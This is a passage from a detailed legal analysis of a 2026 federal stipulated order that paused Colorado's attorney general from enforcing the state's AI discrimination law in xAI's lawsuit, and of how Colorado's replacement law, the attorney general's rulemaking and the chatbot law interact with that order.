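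Companies that are not parties to the case might also have trouble enforcing the order. If Weiser breached paragraph 1 by investigating a Denver hospital, xAI could ask the court to stop him, but it might not want to spend money defending another company. The hospital would be in a weaker position than xAI. In *Blue Chip Stamps v. Manor Drug Stores* (1975), the Supreme Court wrote that nonparties cannot enforce a consent decree, even one intended to benefit them. Rule 71 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a nonparty enforce an order that grants it relief, but the hospital would first have to show that this order did so, which would bring back the dispute over paragraph 1.

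An outside company could therefore expect Weiser not to enforce the law against it, but it could be less sure than xAI of a remedy if he did. It could also lose its protection if xAI won. If the judge granted xAI's injunction after a contested hearing and, following *CASA*, limited it to xAI, the general protection in paragraph 1 would stop covering new conduct fourteen days later. xAI would still have its injunction, but its competitors would have no protection for new conduct unless they sued or the attorney general chose not to enforce the law.

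### What the order left alone

Chung left the text of SB24-205 and its start date unchanged. If legislators had not replaced the law, it would have taken effect on June 30, and businesses would have had to comply even though Weiser could not penalize them for violations. Fisher Phillips was wrong to tell clients that their actions during the protected period "will not be subject to the Colorado law." For example, a contract requiring a software vendor to follow all applicable laws might have obliged it to follow SB24-205 from June 30, and the customer could have sued over a breach.

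The order binds only "the defendant," so it would not have stopped another agency from enforcing the law, but SB24-205 gave that power only to the attorney general. Colorado's district attorneys share responsibility for enforcing the state's Consumer Protection Act in general, but not for enforcing SB24-205. SB26-189 also reserves enforcement to the attorney general, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

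Companies still had to obey other discrimination laws. A rejected job applicant could sue under state or federal civil rights law whether or not an AI system had screened the application. Fisher Phillips reported that such lawsuits were increasing, and Buchalter cites *Mobley v. Workday*, a case over allegedly discriminatory results from Workday's hiring software. SB26-189 adds rules for dividing fault between developers and deployers in discrimination suits under Colorado law. The stay does not affect those suits, because private plaintiffs bring them and paragraph 1 restrains only the attorney general.

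Weiser also kept his other powers over some of the same technology. Davis Wright Tremaine explains that under the Colorado Privacy Act, a business that profiles people for decisions about loans, housing or jobs must describe the logic it uses and let them opt out, with some exceptions where humans are involved. Weiser could investigate a lender for ignoring those duties, or a software company for lying about its product's accuracy, without alleging a violation of SB24-205. Insurers remained subject to a separate Colorado law against unfair discrimination through algorithms and outside consumer data.

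Chung also did not rule on a preliminary injunction, because xAI had not yet requested one. Some reports obscured this. Proskauer referred to "the injunction issued in the xAI case," and LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026) listed "a federal court injunction" among the law's troubles. The order resembles an injunction in that it forbids an official to act, but the word could suggest that a judge had found xAI likely to win, when no judge had considered that question.

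McDermott called the April 27 order a "stipulated order," which is more accurate than Fisher Phillips's label, temporary restraining order. A temporary restraining order is an emergency measure to prevent immediate harm while a judge prepares to hear an injunction motion. It usually lasts 14 days and can be extended once by the same length, or for longer if the other side agrees. xAI had not asked for one, and the April 27 order has no fixed end date.

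### What lawyers told companies to do

In its alert about the federal intervention, Proskauer warned employers that SB24-205 would impose "a host of onerous requirements" if it took effect unchanged. By the second week of May, both chambers had passed SB26-189, and the firm told employers that SB24-205 would probably never take effect in its original form. Squire Patton Boggs had already called the pause "meaningful breathing room" for companies preparing impact assessments and disclosures.

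Few firms advised clients to stop compliance work altogether. An employment law post on American Legal Blogger (2026) called the pause "neither a repeal nor a permanent delay" and warned employers not to neglect AI oversight. Fisher Phillips recommended that employers list every AI tool they used in hiring, evaluation and pay, and ask vendors about each tool's data and known limitations. It also recommended testing the tools for bias, even though Colorado might drop that requirement, because biased hiring was illegal anyway. Baker McKenzie suggested building on the federal NIST framework for managing AI risk, which would remain useful if Colorado changed its law again.

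This was sensible advice for late April. A company could reasonably postpone paperwork that only SB24-205 required, since legislators might abolish the requirement within weeks. It had much less reason to postpone checking whether its software discriminated, because the order did not protect it from a lawsuit by a rejected applicant. A company also had less reason to wait if it accepted Cooper and colleagues' account, in which Weiser had made his promise only to xAI.

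After Polis signed SB26-189, most of the advice focused on its start date of January 1, 2027. McDermott told businesses to have their notices, appeal procedures and recordkeeping ready by then, and LawFuel advised readers to assume the date would not change. LawFuel also reminded law firms that they could be deployers if they used AI to screen applicants or evaluate associates. Snell & Wilmer's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law* (2026) encouraged companies to comment on the attorney general's rules, especially on when a system "materially influences" a decision and what human review is "commercially reasonable."

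Snell & Wilmer wrote that enforcement would not begin until the rulemaking was complete. If the order covers SB26-189 and companies outside the case, it protects those companies for longer, until 14 days after the court rules on a motion that xAI would file only once the rules were final. Planning around that extra time could still be risky, because a company would not know the date of the ruling in advance, and two weeks is very little time to write notices, train reviewers and renegotiate vendor contracts.

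## How could a magistrate judge make this order, and what kind of order is it?

A federal magistrate judge cannot decide a motion for injunctive relief unless every party consents, and the parties in xAI's case had not all consented. Chung treated their request as one to pause a lawsuit, which magistrate judges routinely grant. The power to pause a lawsuit easily covers suspending the deadlines, but whether it covers barring enforcement of a state law is debatable. Nobody in the lawsuit questioned Chung's power to issue the April 27 order, and Weiser would be poorly placed to do so because he asked for the order.

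### How the motion reached Chung

Chung was the first judge on the case. The federal court in Denver assigns some new civil suits at random to a magistrate judge, who can "conduct all proceedings," including the trial, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Consent/Non-Consent Form Pursuant to D.C.COLO.LCivR 40.1(c)*. The magistrate judge can keep the case only if every party consents, according to the same court's *Local Rule D.C.COLO.LCivR 72.2*.

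On April 13 Chung gave the parties until June 2 to return the consent form. xAI's lawyer filed it the next day, and the docket entry, as reproduced by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, reads "All parties do not consent." The entry does not show who declined, and Weiser's lawyers had not yet appeared in the case. Chung could have decided the whole lawsuit, including xAI's injunction motion, only if every party consented. Any appeal from his judgment would then have gone straight to the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Colorado.

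On April 14, the clerk randomly reassigned the case to Chief Judge Domenico and drew Chung as the magistrate judge to assist him. Domenico issued a general referral that day, directing Chung to run the scheduling conference, decide discovery disputes and other "non-dispositive" motions, and hold settlement talks if he thought them useful. Chung could also hold hearings on "dispositive" motions and recommend rulings, but Domenico would decide those motions.

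Lawyers call referrals to magistrate judges "A" or "B" referrals, after two subparagraphs of the governing statute, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Utah's *Part 5 Magistrate Judges*. Under an "A" referral, the magistrate judge issues orders. A "B" referral also covers dispositive motions, on which the magistrate judge writes a report that has no effect until the district judge adopts it. Domenico's general referral cited both subparagraphs.

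His later referrals of the two joint motions are each one line long, and neither specifies whether Chung was to decide the motion or only recommend a ruling. Chung decided the revised motion himself.

### The exception for injunctive relief

Under 28 U.S.C. § 636(b)(1)(A), a district judge may ask a magistrate judge to "hear and determine any pretrial matter" except eight kinds of motion. The exceptions include motions for injunctive relief, for summary judgment, and to dismiss for failure to state a claim. Without the parties' consent, a magistrate judge can only recommend a ruling on these eight kinds of motion. If a party objects, the district judge must consider the disputed parts de novo, meaning without deference to the recommendation.

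The limit has a constitutional basis. Magistrate judges serve fixed terms, without the life tenure that Article III of the Constitution gives district judges. The Tenth Circuit has held that Article III judges must have the final say.

The Tenth Circuit applied the exception strictly in *Quint v. Vail Resorts, Inc.* (2023). Workers who were suing the ski company in Colorado over unpaid wages learned that it had settled with other plaintiffs nationwide, and they filed an emergency motion to stop it from completing the deal. A magistrate judge recommended denying the motion. The district judge reviewed that recommendation under the more lenient standard for routine matters, reasoning that the motion would not dispose of any claim or defense. Tymkovich explained that this was a mistake because the exception covers every motion for injunctive relief, even one that would leave the claims in the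 lawsuit undecided. The mistake did not change the result, since the appeal depended mainly on legal questions that the district judge had reviewed in full anyway.

Domenico was apparently the district judge in *Quint*, since his initials are in the case number. He therefore had good reason to know the rule when he referred xAI's motions to Chung.

Parties also cannot avoid the exception by giving their motion another name. Tymkovich repeated a Tenth Circuit rule from *Ocelot Oil v. Sparrow Industries* (1988) that a motion counts as one of the eight excepted motions if it has "an identical effect." For example, a magistrate judge who permanently throws out a plaintiff's claims as punishment for hiding evidence has involuntarily dismissed the action, which the statute forbids, even if the motion asked only for a "sanction." The word "stay" in the title of the parties' motion therefore does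 not settle what Chung could do with it.

### Was the agreed pause an injunction?

Chung did not explain the source of his authority. Much of the motion needed no explanation, because it asked him to cancel a scheduling conference and suspend deadlines, which is the kind of case management Domenico had assigned to him. Federal magistrate judges in Colorado regularly pause lawsuits on their own authority. One relied on subsection (b)(1)(A) to grant a stay in Eliza Lucero's suit over her arrest during a 2020 protest in Aurora. In *Carroll v. Schrader*, a Colorado district judge reviewed two stays of discovery as non-dispositive orders after the plaintiff asked to have them lifted.

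The part about enforcement is harder to classify. One argument for Chung's authority to order it is that the parties had stipulated to it. A judge ruling on a motion for an injunction normally has to decide whether to impose something on an unwilling party, but Weiser had agreed, so Chung had no such dispute to decide. xAI had yet to make its actual request for injunctive relief, and the order left that for later. On this view, Chung merely recorded a promise that made it sensible to pause the case.

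The argument on the other side starts from paragraph 1 of the April 27 order. In *Nken v. Holder* (2009), the Supreme Court explained that an injunction directs a party's conduct, backed by the court's coercive power, while a stay operates on a judicial proceeding, though it acknowledged that the two can have similar practical effects. Paragraph 3, which suspends the deadlines, is plainly a stay in this sense. But paragraph 1 sets out what a state official "shall not" do outside the courtroom, and it gives xAI, for the time being, much of what its complaint requests.

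Weiser's consent doesn't necessarily change that. In *Carson v. American Brands* (1981), the Supreme Court treated a judge's refusal to approve a settlement as the refusal of an injunction because the settlement would have ordered an employer to change its practices, even though the employer had agreed to the terms. If an agreed order can still be an injunction, the "identical effect" rule suggests that Chung should have written a recommendation and left the order to Domenico.

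The closest precedent is the Tenth Circuit's *The Society of Lloyd's v. Bennett* (2006). Lloyd's, the London insurance market, had won a judgment against Wallace Bennett and was trying to collect from his account at Morgan Stanley. The writ of garnishment freezing the account was about to expire. At a hearing before a magistrate judge, both sides agreed to keep the account frozen while they investigated how much of it belonged to Bennett's wife, and the judge ordered it. Bennett later argued that the order was injunctive relief, which a magistrate judge had no power to grant, and that the writ had therefore lapsed, leaving Lloyd's with no claim to the account.

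The Tenth Circuit called the arguments about the magistrate judge's authority "interesting and complex" and declined to resolve them. It ruled against Bennett because of his stipulation. Whether or not he had accepted the magistrate judge's power over the case as a whole, the court wrote, he had "clearly consented to the very act now complained of" and so had waived any objection.

The same reasoning would apply to Weiser if he challenged the April 27 order, because he agreed to the stipulation and the revised joint motion asked the court to act on it. But *Bennett* gives the order only limited support. The decision is unpublished, so it does not bind later panels, and it concerned the collection of a debt after judgment. It also protects an order from challenges by the people who agreed to it, but does not establish that the magistrate judge had the power to issue it.

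It would have been safer for Domenico to sign the order on Chung's recommendation, and doing so would have taken almost no extra work. All three parties wanted the same terms, so nobody would have objected. The U.S. District Court for the District of Utah cites research finding that district judges adopt nearly all such recommendations, even when parties can contest them. Domenico could still sign the order on a recommendation if someone raised the problem. The judge in *Bennett* did something similar when a question arose about who could sign the final garnishment judgment. She withdrew the original referral and issued a "B" referral, and the magistrate judge sent her a recommendation four days later.

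### The String Cheese Incident factors

To justify the stay, Chung cited "good cause" and five factors from *String Cheese Incident v. Stylus Shows*, a 2006 ruling by the federal court in Colorado. According to *Job Store, Inc. v. Job Store of Loveland, Ohio, LLC*, a later decision from the same court, *String Cheese* approved only a thirty-day pause in discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, while the defendant argued that the court had no jurisdiction over it.

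Three months before the April 27 order, Chung applied the same five factors in *Barnes v. Omnicell*, a wage dispute in which the plaintiff opposed a stay of discovery. He noted that the federal rules do not expressly provide for stays. Judges rely instead on a rule that lets them protect a party from undue burden for good cause, and on *Landis v. North American* (1936), in which the Supreme Court recognized a court's inherent power to manage the cases "on its docket." Chung discussed the factors over several paragraphs in *Barnes* but covered them in one sentence in the April 27 order.

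| Factor | Contested stay in *Barnes* | April 27 order |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff's interest in moving quickly, and the harm from delay | Weighed against a stay, but not strongly | No prejudice to the plaintiff, "who does not oppose the motion" |
| Burden on the defendant | Discovery would be an unfair burden while a motion to dismiss was pending | A stay avoids "burdening the parties with the costs of litigating" |
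| Convenience to the court | A stay would save the court's time, since the pending motion might end the case | A stay "promotes judicial economy and efficiency" |
| Interests of people outside the case | Neutral, because Chung knew of no third party with an interest | A stay "does not negatively impact nonparties" |
| Public interest | Favored a stay, for the same reason as the court's convenience | A stay "is in the public interest" |

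Chung seems to have used standard language for an uncontested stay. The wording about the plaintiff fits a case in which the defendant wants a stay and the plaintiff does not oppose it, but xAI was one of the parties making this motion. The singular "plaintiff" also leaves out the United States, which had filed the revised motion.

Judges in the district examine contested stays more closely because they generally disfavor them. Magistrate Judge Michael Hegarty denied one in *Fresenius Kabi USA, LLC v. Custopharm, Inc.* (2021), a patent suit over a generic thyroid drug. The defendant wanted to delay discovery until the court decided whether the suit belonged in Colorado. Hegarty found that the defendant had identified no specific harm from proceeding with discovery, while the plaintiff had a concrete reason to hurry because no automatic delay was holding up approval of the rival drug.

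Whether the parties agree can determine whether a court grants a stay, even within a single case. In *OrbitCom, Inc. v. Qwest Communications Corporation*, the Colorado court paused the suit while both sides wanted a stay. When they later disagreed about continuing it, the court weighed the factors and denied a further stay.

None of the five factors requires a judge to estimate who will win. Chung made this point in *Barnes* by quoting an earlier Colorado decision, and he found that discovery would burden the defendant "regardless of the merits" of its motion to dismiss. Not requiring that estimate is reasonable when a stay affects only the timing of discovery.

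The String Cheese Incident test is much less suited to pausing enforcement of a state law. Courts developed its factors to decide when to pause a lawsuit under their power over their own dockets, and Weiser's enforcement of SB24-205 was not on the docket. None of the factors substitutes for what xAI would have to prove to win a preliminary injunction.

The mismatch is clearest in the factor about nonparties. Job applicants and tenants had something to lose from a pause in enforcement, but not from a delay in xAI's briefing schedule. Chung's sentence does not distinguish between the two.

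A charitable reading is that he meant the factors to support only the pause in the lawsuit and relied on Weiser's agreement for the rest. That would explain the sentence, since each reason it gives is a normal one for delaying litigation. But the order does not make this distinction, and it grants the whole motion on the same grounds.

### How the order compares with a preliminary injunction

The April 27 order combines a stay of proceedings with an agreed bar on enforcement. Both differ from a preliminary injunction mainly in how a judge reaches them and how a party can challenge them.

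| | Stay of proceedings | Agreed bar on enforcement | Preliminary injunction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A magistrate judge can | Chung did, though arguably a district judge should have | A district judge, unless all parties consent to a magistrate judge |
| What the judge needs | Good cause under the five factors | The defendant's agreement; Chung also cited the five factors | Proof from the challenger, including likely success and irreparable harm |
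| Does the judge weigh the merits? | No | No | Yes |
| How the court enforces it | It holds no proceedings and can reject filings that ignore the stay | Contempt proceedings before Domenico | Contempt proceedings |
| How a party can challenge it | Objection to the district judge within 14 days; usually no immediate appeal | The same objection; an immediate appeal is doubtful | Immediate appeal under 28 U.S.C. 1292(a)(1) |

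If Weiser's office had sent xAI a demand for records in July to find out whether Grok complied with the law, xAI could have asked the court to enforce paragraph 1 or hold Weiser in contempt. Chung could not have punished him. When the parties haven't consented to a magistrate judge deciding the case, 28 U.S.C. § 636(e) requires the magistrate judge to certify the facts to a district judge. Domenico would then have heard the evidence and decided on any penalty.

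In the Tenth Circuit, a party seeking civil contempt must prove by clear and convincing evidence that a valid order existed, and that the defendant knew of it and disobeyed it. In a contempt proceeding, Weiser's lawyers could have argued that paragraph 1 was not valid because Chung lacked the power to issue it. They would then have had to explain why Weiser's stipulation did not waive the point the way Bennett's had.

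Weiser could not have escaped the order just because he is a state official. In *Frew v. Hawkins* (2004), the Supreme Court unanimously held that a federal court could enforce a consent decree in which Texas officials had promised better health care for poor children. It also held that officials can ask the court to change such a decree if they give good reasons, and it recognized that newly elected officials may bring new policies. That case involved a full settlement, but the same approach would probably apply to a temporary agreement like Weiser's. A future attorney general who disliked paragraph 1 would have to ask the court to change it.

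Any party that thought Chung had made a mistake had 14 days to file an objection with Domenico under Rule 72(a) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Under the rule, a party that misses this deadline cannot challenge the mistake later. Some Colorado magistrate judges remind the parties of the deadline in a footnote, as in *Brown v. 7 Eleven Inc.*, but Chung did not. The deadline passed on May 11, and the docket lists no objection.

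Section 636(b)(1)(A) lets Domenico, as the district judge, reconsider Chung's order if it is "clearly erroneous or contrary to law," and it sets no deadline for doing so. This standard gives magistrate judges a lot of leeway on facts and scheduling, but on pure questions of law, as Tymkovich noted, "contrary to law" amounts to full review. If Domenico considered whether Chung could bar enforcement, he would not have to defer to Chung's view.

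An appeal to the Tenth Circuit would be harder. Section 1292(a)(1) allows a party to appeal immediately when a district court grants, refuses or modifies an injunction, and the workers in *Quint* used it after they lost their motion. But when the parties have not consented to have a magistrate judge decide the case, a challenge to the magistrate judge's order goes to the district judge first. Appeals courts also do not normally hear appeals from a party that asked for the order.

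The label could matter more if an attorney general later asked Domenico to lift paragraph 1 and he refused. The state would want to call it an injunction so that it could appeal immediately, while xAI would have a reason to call it an agreed pause in the litigation. The state would probably have the better argument on appeal, because paragraph 1 controls what an official does outside the lawsuit. The same argument would cast doubt on whether Chung should have signed the order.

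### What legal weight the order carries

The order binds Weiser, so he would have to persuade a court to change it before starting a case it forbids. MLex's *Colorado AG's agreement to pause enforcement of state AI law approved* (2026) accurately described the order as an agreement that a judge had approved.

Chung made no finding in the order on the constitutional dispute. Little can be inferred about SB24-205 from his statement that a stay was "in the public interest." In *Barnes*, he based the same factor on saving the court's time and resources, and he gave no sign in April that he meant anything more.

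xAI therefore can't cite the order as evidence that it is likely to win, and opponents of AI laws in other states can't cite it as a ruling that such laws violate free speech or equal protection. They could use it as a model for a deal with a willing attorney general. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists both the relief granted and the prevailing party in the case as "none yet." If xAI files its injunction motion, Domenico can refer it to Chung for a recommendation, but he will have to make the decision himself.

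## What happened to the stay when Colorado replaced the law?

The stay carried over to SB26-189, which Polis signed on May 14, 2026 to replace SB24-205. Businesses must comply with the new law from January 1, 2027, but the April 27 order bars the attorney general from pursuing violations that occur up to 14 days after a ruling on xAI's injunction motion. xAI's deadline to file that motion depends on rules that Weiser had apparently not adopted by early December. Read literally, SB26-189 also did not repeal SB24-205 in time to stop it from taking effect on June 30.

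### How the bill passed

Senators Robert Rodriguez and James Coleman introduced SB26-189 on May 1, four days after Chung's order. The Senate passed it 34 to 1 on May 7 and the House 57 to 6 on May 9, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The Senate accepted the House's amendments on May 12, the day before the session was due to end.

Most of the bill's content predates xAI's lawsuit, although the timing suggests that the lawsuit prompted the bill. Arnold & Porter (2026) trace the governor's working group to the failed special session of August 2025. Weiser's office was a member, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), and the group published its draft more than three weeks before xAI sued. McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked* describes the new law as reflecting the group's recommendations.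 The draft had already dropped the duty of care and the diversity exception, so xAI's complaint cannot have caused their removal. A later change was less favorable to business, cutting the time companies have to fix a violation from 90 days in the March draft to 60 in the final act.

The lawsuit could still have helped the bill pass, though how much is unclear. Legislators had failed to agree on a rewrite twice in 2025, and the federal government's entry into the case gave them another reason to get rid of the old law. But the stay also reduced the pressure on them, because companies would no longer have faced enforcement if legislators missed the June 30 date. The working group deserves most of the credit for what the bill contains.

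### What the new law kept and dropped

SB26-189 still regulates developers and deployers of technology used in consequential decisions, and only the attorney general can enforce it. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that the law eliminates the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, the law also drops the annual impact assessments but keeps penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

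| | SB24-205 | SB26-189 |
|---|---|---|
| Role of the system | A "substantial factor" in the decision | A more than minimal factor that also affects the outcome |
| Duty to prevent discrimination | Reasonable care | None, but other discrimination laws still apply |
| Developers | Documentation for customers, a public summary, and notice to the state of discrimination | Documentation for customers and notice of material updates |
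| Deployers' internal work | Risk program and yearly impact assessments | Records kept for three years |
| After an adverse decision | Principal reasons, correction of data, and human review where technically feasible | Description of the decision and the system's role within 30 days, correction of data, and human review where commercially reasonable |
| Fixing a violation | A defense for businesses that found and fixed it themselves | 60 days after a notice from the attorney general, if a fix is possible |

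Under SB24-205, a landlord who turned down a tenant partly because of an AI-written summary was making a high-risk use of AI. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* is narrower and would not cover that use, because it excludes using a system to summarize information for human review, as long as the system doesn't produce a score, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the decision. The new law also leaves out decisions about legal services and exempts most health care providers in Colorado, except when they make employment decisions.

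The law does not cover general chatbots if nobody markets or configures them for consequential decisions and their terms prohibit that use. The consumer version of Grok probably meets these conditions. xAI's business terms do not expressly prohibit such use, so the law could still cover the business version.

The new law is broader in one respect. SB24-205 excused some deployers with fewer than 50 employees from its most expensive duties. LawFuel reported that the new law had a similar exemption for organizations with 40 or fewer employees, but the signed act contains none. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) confirms that the law applies to organizations of any size, including nonprofits.

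Under SB26-189's rules for dividing fault in discrimination suits, a developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way the developer intended, marketed or contracted for. In most cases, neither company can use a contract to avoid paying for its own share of the fault by making the other pay instead.

### Did SB24-205 ever take effect?

Most lawyers say the 2024 law never took effect. Morrison Foerster (2026) told clients that it "will not take effect" because of the new act, and ArentFox Schiff wrote that Colorado had scrapped it before it could. Legislators almost certainly wanted that result, but the act they passed is hard to reconcile with it.

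Section 1 of SB26-189 repeals part 17 of the Colorado statutes, which SB24-205 created, and replaces it with a new version. Under section 5, the act "takes effect January 1, 2027," except for a few provisions that took effect on passage. The repeal is not one of them, and nothing in the act postpones the old law's start date of June 30, 2026. On the plain wording, SB24-205 therefore took effect on June 30 and remains in force until the end of the year.

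The Colorado Department of Law, which Weiser heads, has treated at least one section of the old law as still in force. In August, its *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose* (2026) cited the rulemaking section "as enacted by SB24-205" as one source of authority for the department's new rules. If the May act had repealed the old part 17 immediately, that section would no longer have existed.

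The department may have needed the old section because of an apparent drafting mistake. The provisions that took effect on passage include the two that require Weiser to write rules, the money for the department and a subsection on adding parties to lawsuits, 6-1-1706(6). That subsection is an odd one to put into effect early. The one just before it grants general rulemaking power to the attorney general, and the drafters probably meant to list that one instead. The general power in the new law does not begin until January 1, so the old section provides that power until then.

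A court could avoid the literal result by finding that legislators plainly meant to replace SB24-205 before it began. They had worked on a replacement for two years, and imposing the old duties for six months first would make little sense. But courts are usually least willing to look past clear wording when it sets an effective date. The department's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* gives only the new law's start date and does not address whether businesses had to follow the old law in the meantime.

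The stay matters more if the literal reading is right. A lender that shelved its impact assessment in May, as many lawyers' alerts implied it could, would have been violating SB24-205 since June 30. Repealing the law on January 1 would not necessarily end the lender's liability. Under Colorado's savings statute, C.R.S. 2-4-303, a repeal does not cancel penalties already incurred unless the repealing act expressly says so. Paragraph 1 of the order protects the lender from those penalties unless the paragraph covers only xAI. In that case, the lender has to rely on the attorney general choosing not to enforce the law against it.

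### How the order applies to the new law

Chung extended paragraph 1 to replacement laws enacted during the 2026 regular session, and SB26-189 fits that description. Both chambers had finished with the bill by May 12, the day before the session was due to end. An attorney general could argue that the order doesn't cover the law because Polis signed it on May 14, but that argument is weak. Governors often sign bills after a session ends, and Polis signed SB24-205 nine days after the 2024 session ended.

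As with the old law, the stay delays enforcement of SB26-189 but not its January 1 effective date, although Davis Wright Tremaine wrote that the law would take effect then "unless delayed" by xAI's lawsuit. A bank that uses a covered system to reject a loan applicant on January 4 must send the required explanation within 30 days. If it doesn't, the attorney general cannot open an investigation into the failure while the order stands.

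In addition to this protection, the new law requires the attorney general to send a notice and give a business 60 days to fix a violation, if it can be fixed, before suing. Sending a notice about conduct in the protected period would probably violate the order, since a notice is the first formal step toward a lawsuit. The 60 days could therefore start only with a notice about a later violation.

The attorney general can skip the 60 days if a business violated the law knowingly or repeatedly. The order does not address whether violations during the protected period count toward "repeatedly." Suppose the bank fails to send 200 explanations before the protection ends and one more afterward. The attorney general could argue that the last failure was a repeat and sue immediately over that one alone. The bank would answer that this punishes it for conduct the order covers. A business that ignores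 the law during the stay would risk such a suit.

### The rulemaking

Unlike SB24-205, SB26-189 requires the attorney general to write rules, so xAI's deadline should eventually arrive. Weiser must adopt rules by January 1, 2027 on what deployers must disclose after an adverse decision and on how people can correct their data and get human review. He may also adopt others, including rules on when a system "materially influences" a decision.

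The Colorado Department of Law took informal comments from June 15 to July 13, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Safety Acts* (2026). It filed proposed rules with the secretary of state on August 11 and promised a revised draft by September 23, but that draft did not come out until October 6. The department's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) set the public hearing for October 26, and written comments were due the same day unless the hearing ran longer.

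The August proposal would have restored part of what legislators removed. According to the department's August statement, deployers would again have to give the principal reasons for an adverse decision.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also objected to the rules' scope in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026). The October draft would presume that a system influenced a decision if its output concerned the person, the decision-maker reviewed the output, and the decision was consistent with it. Crenshaw argues that this confuses correlation with causation, because a loan officer who independently reaches the same answer as the software would trigger the presumption. He has a point, since the statute requires that the output affect the outcome. But the draft lets the lender rebut the presumption, for example by showing that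 the officer independently reviewed substantial information.

The Chamber also objected to making deployers name each source of a person's data, including data brokers, and asked that they be allowed to disclose categories of sources instead. The statute requires disclosure of the "types, categories, and sources" of data, so the department has a reasonable basis for asking for more than categories. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, joined the Consumer Federation of America and the children's group Fairplay in urging stronger rules, and an EPIC lawyer testified at the hearing.

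Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reported that groups from technology, banking and other industries also objected to the short time allowed for implementation. Crenshaw asked for at least twelve months between publication of the final rules and the date their duties take effect.

### When xAI's 28 days begin

As of December 5, there was no sign that Weiser had adopted final rules, so xAI's 28 days had apparently not begun.

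SB26-189 requires Weiser to follow the rulemaking procedure in section 24-4-103 of the Colorado statutes. Under that section, an agency adopts a rule after a hearing and files it with the secretary of state for publication. The rule takes effect 20 days after publication, or on a later date that the rule specifies. The section describes the published text as the rule "as finally adopted," so adoption comes before publication. "Final adoption" in the April 27 order is therefore best read as the day Weiser formally adopts the finished text. The August filing and the October draft were only proposals, and the rules take effect after they have been adopted.

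If Weiser adopted the rules on December 15, for example, xAI would have to file by January 12, 2027. If he adopted them on January 1, the last day the statute allows, xAI would have to file by January 29. If he missed the statutory deadline, xAI's deadline would be later too, because under the order it runs from the date of adoption.

In the December 15 example, suppose xAI files on January 12 and the judge rules on April 1. Paragraph 1 would protect companies for conduct through April 15. The attorney general could pursue a violation on April 16, but if she sent a notice that day and the business could fix the problem, she would have to wait until June 15 to sue. The first ordinary lawsuit under SB26-189 would then come more than five months after the law took effect.

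Weiser has less time if he wants the rules to take effect on January 1, the date set by Rule 1.3 of the proposal from the Colorado Department of Law (2026) and kept in the October draft. Under the 20-day requirement, the secretary of state would have to publish the rules by December 12. Later publication would delay the rules, but not the duties in SB26-189 or xAI's deadline.

### The promise of lenient enforcement

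In its cover letter for the October draft, the department responded to the businesses that wanted more time. Crenshaw quotes the department as saying that the attorney general would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" and "exercise appropriate discretion" while companies came into compliance.

This is hard to reconcile with the April 27 order. If the order protects every company, the attorney general cannot enforce SB26-189 on January 1 even against an egregious violator. The department could then have told businesses that a federal court order already protected them, which would have reassured them much more than a promise of discretion. The department does not mention the order in its August statement or on its rulemaking page, and Weiser's office appears to have published no explanation of how the promise and the order fit together.

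The letter may just describe what the office will do once the stay ends. That would explain the promise, since many companies might not be ready by then. Legislators also gave the department only $46,190 for the fiscal year, assuming the new law would require 0.4 of a full-time employee. With those resources, the office would have to be selective even without a stay.

The office may instead think the order protects only xAI. It would then need a policy for everyone else on January 1, and the letter would supply one. This is weak evidence for the narrow reading of paragraph 1, because the office may have left the lawsuit out of a rulemaking document for other reasons.

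The Chamber did not rely on the order either. Crenshaw complained that a policy statement "does not bind future enforcement decisions" and asked the department to put its policy into the rules or give businesses a grace period. He did not mention the stay in that discussion, although it binds the attorney general and would give the Chamber's members much of what they wanted. His complaint is fair, because Griswold, who takes over as attorney general in January, could drop Weiser's enforcement policy on her own.

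### Does the stay cover the chatbot law?

The same rulemaking covers HB26-1263, the Chatbot Safety Act. The Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026) shows that legislators gave the bill final approval on May 12 and Polis signed it on May 29. From January 1, companies that offer conversational AI to the public must estimate users' ages, tell users they are talking to AI, have a protocol for users who mention suicide, and protect minors from sexual content and simulated emotional dependence. xAI offers Grok to the public, so it probably has to comply.

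Paragraph 1 covers the chatbot law only if that law "amends" SB24-205. It does in form. The bill that the Colorado General Assembly received in February added definitions to section 6-1-1701, which SB24-205 had created. The department says the final law is in part 17 at section 6-1-1708, the next number after the old law's last section, and it cites SB24-205's rulemaking section as authority for the chatbot rules. The two laws also overlap somewhat in substance. SB24-205 required businesses to tell consumers when they were dealing with an AI system. SB26-189 dropped that duty, but the chatbot law imposes it on chatbot operators.

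In most other respects, the chatbot law is a separate law that legislators put in the same part of the statute book. It does not regulate decisions about jobs or loans, and xAI's complaint does not challenge it. The parties' reason for requesting a pause also had nothing to do with child safety rules for chatbots. The House passed HB26-1263 on April 21, three days before the motion, so the parties could have named it if they wanted the stay to cover it.

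The narrower reading is more persuasive, although the wording leaves some doubt. That doubt would help the attorney general if she investigated a chatbot company in January, because courts generally resolve ambiguities in an order in favor of the person accused of contempt. Chatbot operators would therefore be unwise to rely on the stay, and Weiser's promise of discretion could matter to them from the first day.

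## What did the stay mean for the lawsuit?

The stay stopped xAI's lawsuit before any judge had considered its claims, and most of those claims challenge provisions that SB26-189 repeals. If xAI continues, it will probably have to rebuild its case around the new law's disclosure duties, which require less of developers than the old ones did. xAI can also cite the stay if it is accused of waiting too long to sue, which was the main reason a judge in Minnesota refused its request to block another state AI law.

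### Where the case stands

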